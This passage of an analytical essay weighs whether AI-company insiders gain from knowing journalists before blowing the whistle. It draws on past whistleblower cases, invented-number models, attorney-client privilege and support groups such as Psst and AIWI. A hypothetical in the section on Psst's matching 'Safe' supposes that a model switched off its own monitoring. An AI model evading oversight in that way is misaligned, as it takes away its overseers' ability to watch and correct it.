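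Still, both sides usually want an accurate story that doesn't expose the source. A good reporter may also help the source in ways other than publishing the story. When Perrigo reported on Facebook's content moderators in Africa, a support group he was working with gave his source independent legal advice and, after the story came out, psychological support.

### The risk of being misquoted

The author gives three replies to people who fear being misquoted. Misquotation is rarer than they expect, because journalists hate being wrong and look for several sources. People who are worried can also choose to talk to experienced specialists rather than junior reporters. And even an article that misquotes them may be better than it would have been without their help.

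The second reply has support from outside AI. The Harvard School of Public Health's *What Motivates the Press* notes that specialist reporters are more likely to read scientific journals and know other experts. It suggests that talking to them privately about one's own organisation may even make sense, "within the limits of ethics and necessary confidentiality". Those limits are narrow at a frontier AI company.

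Readers mostly criticized the third reply. One asked whether it would be honest to type true statements into a program that posted the opposite of each. Another answered that journalists cherry-pick what people say but don't reverse it. The author argued that even if one statement in ten came out wrong, the nine accurate ones could outweigh it. A reader replied that the tenth might be the most important, since a journalist with an agenda would distort whatever mattered most. The author thought errors were more likely to occur where nobody checks, such as in a hurried explanation of how a model works.

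If each of the nine accurate statements is worth one unit, the total is negative only if the error does more than nine units of harm. That will rarely happen when a professor explains published research, but it could easily happen to an insider if a single misquotation makes it look as if she revealed a secret.

Outsiders can also defend themselves in ways that insiders can't. In *Talking to journalists*, the blogger at worldspiritsockpuppet is not very worried about a hostile article because they could publicly disagree with it, but adds that this might be different for someone with more information to hide. An anonymous source cannot publicly correct a quotation without revealing that it was hers.

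One commenter on utilistrutil's post recommends recording the interview and getting permission to publish the recording. That works well for a named expert, but a recording of an anonymous insider would be the best evidence against her.

The risk of being misquoted gives an employee one reason to contact a reporter early. With her employer's permission, she can give the reporter an on-the-record quote about something already public and see whether the reporter quotes her accurately before anything important depends on it.

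### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much prior contact might help. Suppose an insider has to pass five hurdles before a newspaper publishes her disclosure. Each number is the share of insiders who would pass that hurdle.

| Hurdle | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| She learns of something serious enough to disclose | 0.6 |
| She accepts the risk to her job, money and friendships | 0.3 |
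| She has evidence and decides that the press should have it | 0.4 |
| She finds a journalist and trusts them | 0.5 |
| The journalist confirms the story and publishes it | 0.5 |

If the hurdles are independent, so that passing one does not change the chance of passing another, the chance of passing all five is their product:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 1.8%

Now suppose that prior contact raises the chance of finding and trusting a journalist from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else:

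0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0324, or 3.24%

Among 1,000 insiders, disclosures would rise from 18 to about 32. That is a large relative improvement, but almost 97% of insiders would still disclose nothing. Even if every insider had a journalist she trusted completely, only 36 would disclose. Raising the chance that an insider accepts the personal risk from 0.3 to 0.6, perhaps through better legal protection, would also raise disclosures to 36.

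The author could fairly reply that they promised only to remove one excuse. But the calculation so far leaves out insiders who lose their jobs because of the contact. If companies dismissed 3% of the insiders who made early contact, 30 in every 1,000 would lose their jobs, about two for each additional disclosure. If those 30 then never disclosed anything, the gain would also fall slightly, from 14 disclosures to 13.

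Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the disclosures contain. A report that stopped a company from releasing a model that could kill people would easily justify the loss of thirty jobs, but that loss would be hard to justify for 14 articles saying that the race is intense. Most of the people who benefited would also not be the ones who lost their jobs.

### What changes if the hurdles are not independent

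The hurdles probably affect one another. People brave enough to risk their careers may also be more likely to find a journalist without any preparation. For example, half of all insiders might be able to find one, but 90% of those who had got past the first three hurdles might. Prior contact could then raise that group's chance of finding a journalist only from 90% to, say, 95%.

Contact might also change the other hurdles. Knowing a sympathetic reporter could make an insider a little more willing to take the risk, and make the reporter more likely to believe her and pursue the story. But giving anonymous quotes could satisfy her conscience and make her less willing to take the risk. The table shows the effect of each possibility, again with invented numbers and before counting dismissals.

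| Assumption | Without prior contact | With prior contact | Extra disclosures per 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hurdles | 1.8% | 3.24% | 14 |
| Determined insiders would find a journalist anyway (0.9 rises to 0.95) | 3.24% | 3.42% | 2 |
| Contact also raises willingness (0.3 to 0.35) and the chance of publication (0.5 to 0.6) | 1.8% | 4.54% | 27 |
| Anonymous quotes reduce willingness (0.3 to 0.2) | 1.8% | 2.16% | 4 |
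| Independent hurdles, but only 6% of insiders learn of something serious | 0.18% | 0.32% | 1 |

If anonymous quotes reduced willingness below about 0.17, prior contact would lead to fewer disclosures than no contact. That would be a large fall, so prior contact probably increases the number of disclosures. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

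The last row may be the most realistic, since surely fewer than 60% of insiders will learn of something serious enough to disclose. Everyone who makes early contact risks dismissal, but only those who later have something to disclose can use the contact. With a dismissal rate of 3%, the last row implies 30 lost jobs for one or two extra disclosures.

The advice therefore suits some insiders much better than others. A safety tester who regularly sees alarming results has more reason to know a journalist than an engineer who maintains the billing system. The tester would also be among the first people the company suspected after a leak.

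## What past cases show about earlier contact with journalists

Nobody has measured how much prior contact with a journalist helps, but several famous whistleblowers and the journalists they dealt with have described how they met. The table compares six cases.

| Source | What they disclosed, and to whom | Who made the first approach | Contact before publication | What happened to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
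| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to The New York Times | Neither; they met in Vietnam | At least three years | The government prosecuted him, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 |
| Jeffrey Wigand, 1996 | What the tobacco company Brown & Williamson knew about its products, to CBS | Accounts differ | About two years | His former employer sued him and hired investigators |
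| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | US military and diplomatic records, to the website WikiLeaks | Manning | None with the newspapers she called | A court sentenced her to 35 years, and she served about seven |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), to Glenn Greenwald and others | Snowden | Six months | The government charged him with espionage, and he settled in Russia |
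| Reality Winner, 2017 | An NSA report on Russian hacking, to The Intercept | Winner | An exchange about a podcast | A court sentenced her to five years and three months |
| Frances Haugen, 2021 | Facebook's internal research and other documents, to The Wall Street Journal | The reporter | Nine months | She named herself, and nobody prosecuted her |

Only Ellsberg had prior contact in the strict sense of knowing his journalist before he had the documents. Wigand met his CBS producer after losing his job, and Haugen answered a reporter because of something Facebook had just done. Wigand's and Haugen's cases show what knowing a journalist can change, but they are weaker evidence that it helps to get to know one while nothing is wrong.

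### Two strangers whom journalists ignored

In early 2010, a blizzard stranded Manning, an army intelligence analyst on leave from Iraq, at her aunt's house in Maryland. She phoned The Washington Post and offered information that she said would be enormously valuable to the public. The woman she spoke to said the paper might be interested, but senior editors would have to see the material first. After about five minutes, Manning concluded that the woman did not take her seriously. She described the call to a military court three years later. Freedom of the Press Foundation released a recording of her statement in *Help Spread Bradley Manning's Words Across the Internet*, which uses her former name.

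She then left a message on The New York Times's line for news tips, with her phone number and email address, but nobody replied. She thought of visiting the office of Politico, a political news site, but snow made it hard to travel, so she sent the records to WikiLeaks. Poynter's *NYT doesn't remember call from Bradley Manning* reports that the Times later said it had no record of her contacting it. That does not refute her account, since she said she had reached only an answering machine.

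On 1 December 2012, Snowden emailed Greenwald, a journalist who often wrote about surveillance, under the name Cincinnatus. He asked Greenwald to install encryption software and would not say who he was or what he had until Greenwald did. Greenwald (2014) explains in *No Place to Hide* that people often offered him a "huge story" that turned out to be nothing, so he did not want to spend time on software for a stranger. He promised twice to deal with it and never did, even after Snowden made him a ten-minute instructional video. Greenwald had already admitted part of this in *Snoop Snoop Song* (Harper's, 2013), soon after the first Snowden articles appeared.

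Snowden reached Greenwald through Laura Poitras, a documentary filmmaker who had also received anonymous emails from Snowden and had taken them seriously. Greenwald had known Poitras since 2010 and had later written about the border officials who kept detaining her. In April 2013 she showed him two of the emails in a hotel restaurant. She asked him to leave his phone in his room, a precaution he had tended to dismiss when activists suggested it, and he agreed because the advice came from her. He believed the emails that day, although both knew the writer might be an impostor.

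An acquaintance therefore made a great difference, but it was between two journalists. Poitras had no more reason than Greenwald to trust Cincinnatus.

Both cases support the claim that journalists can ignore a stranger with something important. But Manning and Snowden also wanted journalists to show interest before seeing the material, and Snowden would not say where he worked. An AI insider who wanted to hide her name and employer from the journalist at first would be in much the same position as Snowden. An introduction from someone the journalist trusts might help her more than a year of casual conversation with the journalist.

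### Encouragement during a long disclosure

In late 2020 Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, was looking for sources inside Facebook. According to Stelter, Horwitz messaged employees on LinkedIn and heard nothing for a month. In December Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team, which handled threats to elections and public safety. Haugen, who had worked on political misinformation, replied to Horwitz the same day.

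Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen vetted Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz before she trusted him. *How the Facebook whistleblower vetted a WSJ reporter* (Roush, 2021) quotes a New York Times article that says they first met on a hiking trail in Oakland. She liked his reporting on Facebook's part in spreading violent Hindu nationalism in India, and had the impression that he would support her as a person. Horwitz said in The Daily Beast's *How WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Got the Facebook Whistleblower to Talk* that nothing at first suggested that a huge set of documents was coming.

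*Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) is the transcript of a 2022 on-stage conversation about their relationship. Haugen said she almost gave up at times because she feared that someone was reading their messages. Horwitz helped her think through the risks. After she moved to a new boss and had to prove herself again, he kept reminding her why she had contacted him. His questions also showed her what outsiders did not know and wanted to know, which can be hard to judge for someone who works on a system every day.

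Haugen's contact with Horwitz is the best evidence in these cases that knowing a journalist can help someone disclose. Horwitz was most useful in the months after the first call, when Haugen might have lost interest or nerve. The post by utilistrutil is about making the first call easier and does not mention this later help.

Horwitz had less to lose than Haugen did. He said that for him it was "all upside", and that the worst outcome would have been some wasted effort. He recalled that towards the end she expected the company to catch her "basically every morning", and he could not tell her that she would be all right. He said he never asked her to take particular documents, though he agreed that he had pushed her.

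Knowing each other beforehand did not prevent conflict either. The Journal had told her it would start publishing within a month or six weeks, but it took four months. She had also wanted news organisations outside the English-speaking world to have the documents, and she eventually shared them with a group of other outlets. Horwitz worried about how some of the people around her were protecting her.

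Haugen had other support. She had lived with her parents for six months during the pandemic and could talk to them about what she saw at work. She also believed millions of lives were at stake, and said she could never have forgiven herself if she had not told Horwitz or someone else. Without Horwitz, she might well have found another reporter.

Manning began talking regularly with someone from WikiLeaks only after she had started disclosing documents. *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013) describes near-daily online conversations with a person she called Nathaniel, whom she believed to be Julian Assange, the site's founder, or someone close to him. She had few friends in her unit and looked forward to talking to him after work, and she continued to send documents during those months. She was disappointed when WikiLeaks declined to publish her material on Iraqi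 police who had detained people for printing criticism of the prime minister.

She later thought the friendship had been artificial and had mattered more to her than to him. She did not say that it made her disclose more, but a lonely source who wants to please their only friend may find it hard to stop disclosing information.

### Practice on another company's documents

Of the six cases, Wigand's early work with CBS is the closest to the low-stakes practice that utilistrutil recommends. He was vice-president for research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in March 1993. The company then sued him for discussing his severance terms with a colleague, and he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement, according to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*.

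Frontline reports that Wigand contacted Lowell Bergman, a producer of the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but in the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand goes on the record about 'The Insider'*, Wigand says he refused to meet Bergman at first. When they met in a Louisville hotel, Bergman showed him internal papers from another tobacco company, Philip Morris, about cigarettes designed to be less likely to start fires.

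Bergman needed an expert to explain the papers, and Wigand agreed to do it for pay. His contract with CBS barred any questions about Brown & Williamson, so he could see how Bergman worked without breaking his confidentiality agreement.

He later gave *60 Minutes* an interview about Brown & Williamson itself. According to American Journalism Review, Bergman had worked with him for seven months and expected to need at least another month to check the allegations when CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, intervened. In November 1995 she ordered the programme to drop the story, with management's backing. CBS feared Brown & Williamson would sue it for inducing Wigand to break his agreement. Bergman later told Frontline that CBS had stopped the story "in mid-stride".

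The interview finally aired in February 1996. By then Brown & Williamson had hired law firms to sue Wigand, investigators to search his past, and a publicist to help plant damaging stories about him. McSpotlight's *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* includes the broadcast transcript.

Wigand may have been right to trust Bergman, but Bergman did not decide what CBS aired. An AI insider could likewise know a reporter for years and never meet the lawyer who decides whether the story runs. She might also find it harder to practice as Wigand did, by explaining another company's documents to a journalist. Wigand no longer worked for a tobacco company, whereas an engineer at Anthropic who wanted to explain OpenAI's documents would still have to consider Anthropic's press rules.

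### A promise that the journalist broke

Ellsberg had the longest acquaintance with his journalist, Neil Sheehan of The New York Times, and for a while it made him less likely to contact him. They knew each other from Vietnam, and in 1968 Ellsberg had given Sheehan top-secret information. "For that very reason," Ellsberg writes in his memoir, he tended to avoid Sheehan afterwards (quoted in *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in "Secrets"*). He doesn't explain further, but someone investigating a second leak might well have started with the people Sheehan knew.

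Ellsberg started copying the Pentagon Papers in 1969 and took them to members of Congress because he thought this was legally safer and would be more effective than going to the press. In autumn 1970 he ran into Sheehan at a dinner party. Sheehan complained that his editors had lost interest in Vietnam, so Ellsberg decided there was no point in offering him the papers, according to The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023). A stranger who called the newspaper might have got a more encouraging answer.

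Ellsberg approached Sheehan again in March 1971 only because some researchers at a think tank urged him to. They did not tell him that they had already given Sheehan about 1,000 pages of the study. Ellsberg and Sheehan talked all night in Sheehan's basement, and Sheehan's passion about the war convinced Ellsberg that Sheehan was the right person.

Ellsberg agreed to let Sheehan read the study and take notes, but not copy it until the Times had committed to publishing. He feared that someone at the newspaper would alert the FBI before anything appeared in print. Sheehan promised not to copy it before then, and Ellsberg left him a key to the apartment where the papers were. Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, predicted that Sheehan would copy them.

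Sheehan copied everything. For weeks he told Ellsberg that his editors were still undecided, while a team from the Times was writing the articles in a New York hotel. Ellsberg eventually gave him a copy, not knowing he already had one. Ellsberg learned that publication was imminent only the day before, from another Times employee who was upset that it would spoil his own book. He had a full set of the papers at home that day and had to hide them quickly. A former Times reporter named him on the radio soon afterwards.

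Sheehan gave his side in a 2015 interview that he did not allow the Times to publish until he died, and Portside's *How Neil Sheehan Got the Pentagon Papers* reprints the article. The Intercept quotes Sheehan explaining that Ellsberg had left "tracks on the ceiling, on the walls, everywhere". Ellsberg had by then told several senators, a think tank and a Boston Globe reporter about the papers, so Sheehan had good reason to fear that the government would find out, but he could still have told Ellsberg the truth. Ellsberg said he would have accepted the copying if he had known that the Times was serious, and that he forgave Sheehan when he saw the front page.

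Ellsberg had more reason to trust Sheehan than a few harmless interviews could have given him, because Sheehan had apparently protected him after the leaks of 1968. Sheehan's earlier conduct was still a poor guide to what he would do with the biggest story of his career. Ellsberg would probably not have given a stranger the key to the apartment where he kept the Pentagon Papers.

### Innocent emails as evidence

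In May 2017 The Intercept received a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor in Augusta, Georgia, had mailed it. The Intercept's journalists showed a copy to the government to check that it was real, and one of them told a contractor that the envelope came from Augusta.

According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report, and the agency found that six people had done so. Of the six, only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept from her work computer. She had written weeks earlier to ask for a podcast transcript. The FBI arrested her two days before the article appeared.

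Investigators would probably have found her anyway, since they had only six people to question. But a harmless request helped them identify her, and it had not led to a relationship with any journalist there who might have protected her.

The Intercept's editor later admitted that the publication had not met its own standards in handling the document. Greenwald and Poitras had helped found it after the Snowden disclosures, so even an outlet with unusual experience of working with secret sources can expose a source.

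### How whistleblowers say they choose

Two interview studies give a broader picture than these six cases, though neither is large. For *Human Sources* (2013), Dreyfus, Lederman and colleagues interviewed five whistleblowers and 19 journalists from 11 countries between 2010 and 2012. The whistleblowers' stories had all appeared in major media. The countries did not include the United States, and most of what the study reports about whistleblowers comes from the journalists.

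Almost everyone interviewed said that whistleblowers want to correct an injustice, and many called this the most common motive. Revenge came next, but mainly the journalists mentioned it. One whistleblower said he wanted revenge only for how people had treated him after he spoke out.

Whistleblowers cared most about whether a news outlet could bring about change and whether it could keep them anonymous. Several put change first. They also looked at the journalist's reputation and earlier stories on the same subject, as Haugen did with Horwitz's articles on India. An insider can judge a journalist's reputation and earlier stories without contacting the journalist.

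Some whistleblowers first tested journalists by giving them a small piece of information, to see whether they kept it secret when asked and could make a good story out of it. This is close to what utilistrutil suggests. The study does not report how many whistleblowers did this, or whether the journalists who passed later behaved better than others.

According to Dreyfus and colleagues, the whistleblowers who chose journalists most carefully were those who went to the press first or very early, usually because they thought the wrongdoing came from the top of their organisation. Others turned to the media after trying everything else, and by then their complaints were often already public. Early contact seems more useful to the first group, because they have more to hide and more freedom to choose a journalist.

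One journalist in the study corresponded for years with a source whose name he never learned, and trusted him because his information kept proving accurate. An insider could therefore build a record of accuracy with a reporter without giving her name. But another journalist refused to deal with anonymous sources. Staying anonymous is also difficult, as with one source who disguised his voice with a synthesizer but called from a phone that displayed its number.

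Interviewees gave little encouragement about how whistleblowers fare. One journalist said he would mostly advise them against going to the press "if I was considering their interests rather than mine".

Assmann interviewed 16 American whistleblowers for *Whistleblowers and their faith in journalism*, all of whom had contacted journalists between the 1970s and the 2010s. They consistently described trusting individual journalists. They most valued reporters who protected sources and got facts right, followed by those who knew the subject and were willing to listen. The study suggests that personal trust matters. It doesn't show that this trust takes long to form, and Haugen seems to have formed a favourable view of Horwitz on one walk.

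The Government Accountability Project tells journalists that most whistleblowers who approach them are ordinary employees who have already complained to managers, and that many find themselves in "an alien world of strangers". If so, many of the disclosures that reach the press come from people who had no prior contact with journalists, though they may find the experience frightening.

### What is known about contact in AI cases

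The best-known AI disclosures are less useful for this comparison, because accounts of them focus on what the insiders said, not how they met the reporters. Neither Daniel Kokotajlo's case nor Jacob Coxon's shows that knowing a journalist beforehand was necessary. Kokotajlo confirmed online that he had refused OpenAI's exit agreement before Vox published its article, so a journalist could have found him without an introduction. Coxon announced his resignation on X himself.

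Cases in which knowing a journalist beforehand did matter would be harder to spot. The five people who told reporters about OpenAI's security problems stayed anonymous, and describing how they knew the reporters could help identify them. Haugen and Horwitz could talk about their meetings because she had already given up her anonymity, but an AI insider who still has a job to protect has no reason to be so open.

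### Why people who know journalists may disclose more anyway

Horwitz's encouragement helped Haugen, and Sheehan deceived Ellsberg. But nobody can work out from six famous examples whether an engineer who gets to know a reporter today is more likely to be helped or deceived.

Even a survey showing that whistleblowers often knew journalists beforehand would not settle whether knowing one helps. Nieman Lab notes that whistleblowers often make the first contact themselves, so some may have got to know a journalist because they already wanted to disclose something.

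A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 insiders are determined to disclose something, and half of them do so whether or not they know a journalist. The other 900 never disclose anything. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 determined insiders get to know a journalist, but only 90 of the other 900 do.

| | Know a journalist | Know no journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Determined insiders | 60 | 40 |
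| Other insiders | 90 | 810 |
| Disclosures | 30 | 20 |
| Share who disclose | 20% | 2.4% |

In this example, insiders who know a journalist are more than eight times as likely to disclose as those who don't, even though knowing one has no effect on whether anyone discloses.

In the real cases, too, the sources seem to have been determined to act before the conversations that led to publication. Haugen left Horwitz's messages unanswered for a month and replied on the day she decided that Facebook needed outside pressure. Snowden had made up his mind before he wrote to Greenwald. Ellsberg had been offering the Pentagon Papers to senators for more than a year before he told Sheehan about them. Haugen's case suggests that contact can still keep a determined person from giving up.

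The record also omits acquaintances with journalists that lead to no disclosure. Horwitz messaged many employees and found one source like Haugen. Perrigo was also covering Facebook in the summer of 2021, and was sure that someone inside would eventually produce hard evidence. When Haugen did, she had already been talking to Horwitz for months. Nobody counts the Facebook employees who met a journalist that year and never disclosed anything, or those who lost their jobs over such a meeting.

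Failed approaches by strangers are even harder to find. Beri and Baker's 30 cases include only tips that succeeded. The public knows about Manning's unanswered message because a court later asked her to explain her actions. If Snowden had given up in February 2013, Greenwald might have remembered him, if at all, only as "Cincinnatus", a stranger who kept asking him to install encryption software.

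## Lawyers and support groups as the first outside contact

An insider who gets to know a journalist in advance wants someone outside the company she can trust. She has to judge the journalist's character herself, and Daniel Ellsberg partly misjudged Neil Sheehan after knowing him for years. She needs less evidence to trust a lawyer, who has a legal duty to keep her secrets and act in her interest, and can lose the right to practise for breaking it.

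Many people ask friends first. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, helped OpenAI test GPT-4 and thought the testing project was inadequate and the early safety measures ineffective. He consulted friends in AI safety, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI dismissed him from the project. A lawyer might not have kept him on the project, but could have told him beforehand whether any law protected an outside tester.

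### What legal privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep secret what she and her lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. In the United States, it can begin before she hires the lawyer. Suppose Dana Reyes, the invented engineer at Northfield, calls a lawyer to ask whether she may report that her company released a model before finishing its safety tests. The call is normally privileged even if she pays nothing and the lawyer turns down the case.

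Attorney-client privilege protects conversations with a lawyer, but not the facts discussed in them. If Northfield sued Reyes, it could not make her repeat what she told her lawyer, but it could ask her under oath whether she had copied the test results. Giving her lawyer a copy of the results would not make them privileged.

She also has to check whose lawyer she is talking to. Several frontier AI companies tell staff they can take concerns to the legal department, but those lawyers represent the company. Any privilege in that conversation belongs to Northfield, which could later reveal what she said.

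Reyes can lose the privilege by telling a friend or a reporter what her lawyer advised, or by emailing her lawyer from a work computer. In 2011 a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged, because she had sent them from a work computer that her employer had warned staff it might monitor.

Privilege doesn't cover a request for help with a crime or fraud. Most states also let a lawyer reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, although California limits this to criminal acts. That exception is unlikely to apply to a client who fears that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but it might apply to one who says that a particular customer is using a model to build a weapon.

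A lawyer may also be unable to accept everything an insider wants to hand over. For example, the federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with a lawyer may not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law. *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, an encrypted contact form on Hush Line, advises people to talk to a lawyer before taking any confidential information from work.

### Asking an expert without naming the company

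A lawyer can explain the law but may not know whether a strange test result is dangerous. In late 2024 AIWI launched a service for insiders who are unsure whether what they have seen is dangerous. AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains that the insider sends a question through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. She leaves out confidential details and anything that would identify her employer.

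AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous voice call to refine the question, then look for experts with no ties to her company. The experts must agree to confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. The service is free, but AIWI doesn't promise that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

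AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at an invented company that does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After the call, he instead asks what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations and what leading labs have done. He gets answers in about three weeks and uses them to persuade his team to change its policy.

Tom's question is easy to make anonymous because many labs could have the same problem. An engineer who has seen a new kind of failure would find it harder to ask anonymously, since the detail an expert needs might reveal which company built the model. The experts also can't check whether she has described the problem correctly. And three weeks is too long if the company plans to release the model on Friday.

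AIWI is not a law firm, and its *Contact Hub* tells people who want help choosing a support group to leave out the details of their concern, because the conversation is not privileged and could come out in a later court case. A lawyer can consult experts on the insider's behalf. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* describes those exchanges as privileged, but courts generally agree only if the lawyer needs the expert's help to give legal advice.

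### Which groups provide lawyers, and who pays

Psst, a non-profit founded in September 2024, gives free initial legal consultations to insiders, mainly in technology and the US government. It aims to set up a meeting within five days. If the insider wants to go further, Psst can help them approach a regulator, Congress or a journalist it trusts. According to AIWI's *Psst*, the group accepts concerns about conduct that is legal, which covers much of what worries AI insiders. It isn't suited to cases involving classified information, and it doesn't accept large dumps of documents.

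Psst had about 100 requests for help in its first year, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. One came from Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, who sued Meta for allegedly ignoring major security flaws. Psst found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him.

The Signals Network offers legal help, psychological support, safe housing and money to whistleblowers in several industries. The Signals Network's *2025* (2026) reports that the group received 556 requests in 2025, 268% more than in 2024, and directly supported 79 people, 97.5% more. Those growth rates imply about 151 requests and 40 people supported in 2024, so the number of people supported per 100 requests fell from about 26 to 14. Requests more than tripled again in early 2026, according to The Signals Network's *Awareness & More People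 Speaking Up* (2026). Many requests in 2025 may have been outside the group's remit, but an insider can't count on a group having room for her.

Whistleblower Aid represents insiders from large technology companies, government and national security. AIWI reports that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in technology, and that its clients have included Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. LASST, founded in 2024, specialises in AI safety. It gives free legal advice and grants towards legal costs in the United States. The grants are also open to people who support a whistleblower, such as relatives and journalists.

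Less is public about who funds these groups. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst's money came from individual donors and a private technology foundation that she did not name. An insider might want to know which one, because technology fortunes often include shares in AI companies. The Signals Network asks the public for donations. AIWI names its staff and its German host organisation, Whistleblower Netzwerk, on its introductory page, but no funders. Labenz said he had given AIWI modest donations and helped it raise money. Whistleblower Aid charges clients only a small share of any reward they receive from the SEC.

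### Three employees who each know part of the story

Psst's most unusual service is the Safe, an online store for concerns that its lawyers can match with those of other people. Suppose three Northfield employees each know something:

- Reyes knows that the company released a model before finishing its safety tests.
- Omar, who maintains the servers, saw the model switch off its own monitoring.
- Lena, who works on policy, read a letter telling a regulator that all the tests were complete.

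None of them will act alone, because Reyes suspects the early release was legal, Omar assumes someone fixed the problem, and Lena has no reason to think the letter was false.

Each of them writes a description in the Safe from a personal device. Psst lets them send the deposit to a lawyer now, keep it encrypted until another deposit matches it, or save it privately with a date stamp. All three people choose to wait for a match. The software encrypts what they wrote, but Psst's lawyers can see the company's name and the area of work. If two deposits match, the lawyers decrypt them and contact each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together.

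If all three match and agree to share what they know, they can allege that Northfield misled a regulator about a model it knew could evade monitoring, which none of them could have alleged alone. Their legal position might also improve. In California, section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law, and they may now have it.

Matching also makes it easier for someone to come forward first. Jennifer Gibson, one of Psst's founders, told TIME that several insiders may share a concern without finding each other, because nobody wants to be the first to take a risk. A company looking for one leaker who knew all three facts might find nobody, but if only five people saw the letter to the regulator, Lena would still be one of five suspects.

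One of Psst's first cases involved a group of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies. Gibson said Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had provided the information. That supports disclosing as a group, but these people had already left Microsoft, so it could not fire them. Mark MacGann, who leaked Uber's internal files, praised Psst's matching in comments to GIJN, but he sits on Psst's founding board, according to its *About Us*.

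### What can go wrong with matching

The most likely failure is that nobody else makes a deposit. The table assumes that each of the three employees independently has the same chance of using the Safe.

| Chance that each employee uses it | Chance that someone who does finds at least one match | Chance that all three use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

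A match would be more likely if one event, such as a news report about the model, prompted all three to act. But the Safe had received only 55 submissions in its first year, from the whole technology industry and government. Gibson told GIJN that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, so even fewer were waiting for a match, though the Safe had found at least one.

The Safe could also miss a real match. Gibson loosely modelled it on Callisto, a system that lets college students report sexual assaults and matches reports that identify the same perpetrator. Reports of the same danger are much harder to match. Reyes might file her concern under testing, Omar under security and Lena under policy. Psst's lawyers might notice that all three work at Northfield, but the entries would not match by area of work.

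A false report could make a weak concern look stronger, and so could two honest reports based on the same rumour. A company could also make a false deposit to find out whether anyone else had complained. Psst would not reveal the other person's name, but a call about a match would confirm that someone else had complained.

ASML, a Harvard laboratory that works on social media, has built prototypes to help Psst check where depositors work without learning their names. With one, an employee sends a harmless-looking email, such as a shopping list containing a unique code, from her work account, and a server checks the company's digital signature on it. Another checks that the user is connected to the company's network, although Psst currently tells depositors never to use a work network. Neither of these tools would stop a company investigator, because the investigator also works there.

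Encryption protects the deposits if someone breaks into the database, but the lawyers hold the key. TIME noted that someone could sue Psst to get it. Psst promises to fight any such attempt, and attorney-client privilege should help, but the claim to privilege is weaker for a note someone saved privately without asking for legal advice.

Another ASML prototype would split each encrypted deposit between several independent servers and release it only after a set number of matching reports arrived. If Psst set the number at three, its lawyers could not read Reyes's and Omar's deposits until Lena made hers. That would protect the deposits from a breach or a court order, but nobody would learn about the danger if Lena never used the Safe.

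Waiting has a drawback even when the technology works. Reyes might eventually have reported the tests on her own, but once her concern is in the Safe, she may feel she has done enough. And if the three do match, Omar may want to keep his job while Lena wants to call a newspaper, so they may need separate lawyers.

### Lawyer, support group or journalist

| | Lawyer | Support group | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
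| Confidentiality | Privileged, with exceptions | Privileged only with the group's lawyers | A promise, backed by shield laws in most states |
| Cost to the insider | Free through some groups, otherwise possibly very high | Usually free | Free |
| Speed | Often days for a first consultation | Days for a consultation, weeks for expert answers | Hours for a reply, often months for a story |
| Reach | Courts, regulators and the employer | Lawyers, experts, regulators and journalists | The public |
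| Whose interests come first | The client's | The insider's, within the group's mission | The readers' and the publication's |

AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, so free help matters even to well-paid engineers. Some lawyers charge nothing unless they win, so they are more interested in cases with money to recover. A lawyer paid from an SEC reward has a reason to favor filing a complaint with the SEC.

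A lawyer's loyalty to the client can also keep important information from the public. If Reyes has found a danger that breaks no law, and no law protects her for reporting it, a good lawyer may well tell her to stay silent. A group founded to bring information to the public may be more willing to help her find a way to speak, though Psst and AIWI both say they never push anyone to disclose.

These groups can give an insider much of what she might gain from knowing a journalist. Psst offers media training and can introduce her to a reporter, as Laura Poitras did for Edward Snowden. The groups can also provide some of the encouragement that Jeff Horwitz gave Haugen. Psst can advise her on legal steps to take before publication, which it says journalists "ethically cannot" do.

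But only a journalist can investigate and publish a story independently. A reporter could find Omar and Lena by calling people at Northfield, without waiting for them to use the Safe. She could then ask the company for a response and publish even if no law had been broken. Insiders seem to value this. AIWI has documented 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously and six in which they gave their names. It also found that anonymous disclosure through journalists had recently become much more common.

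### The order that advisers recommend

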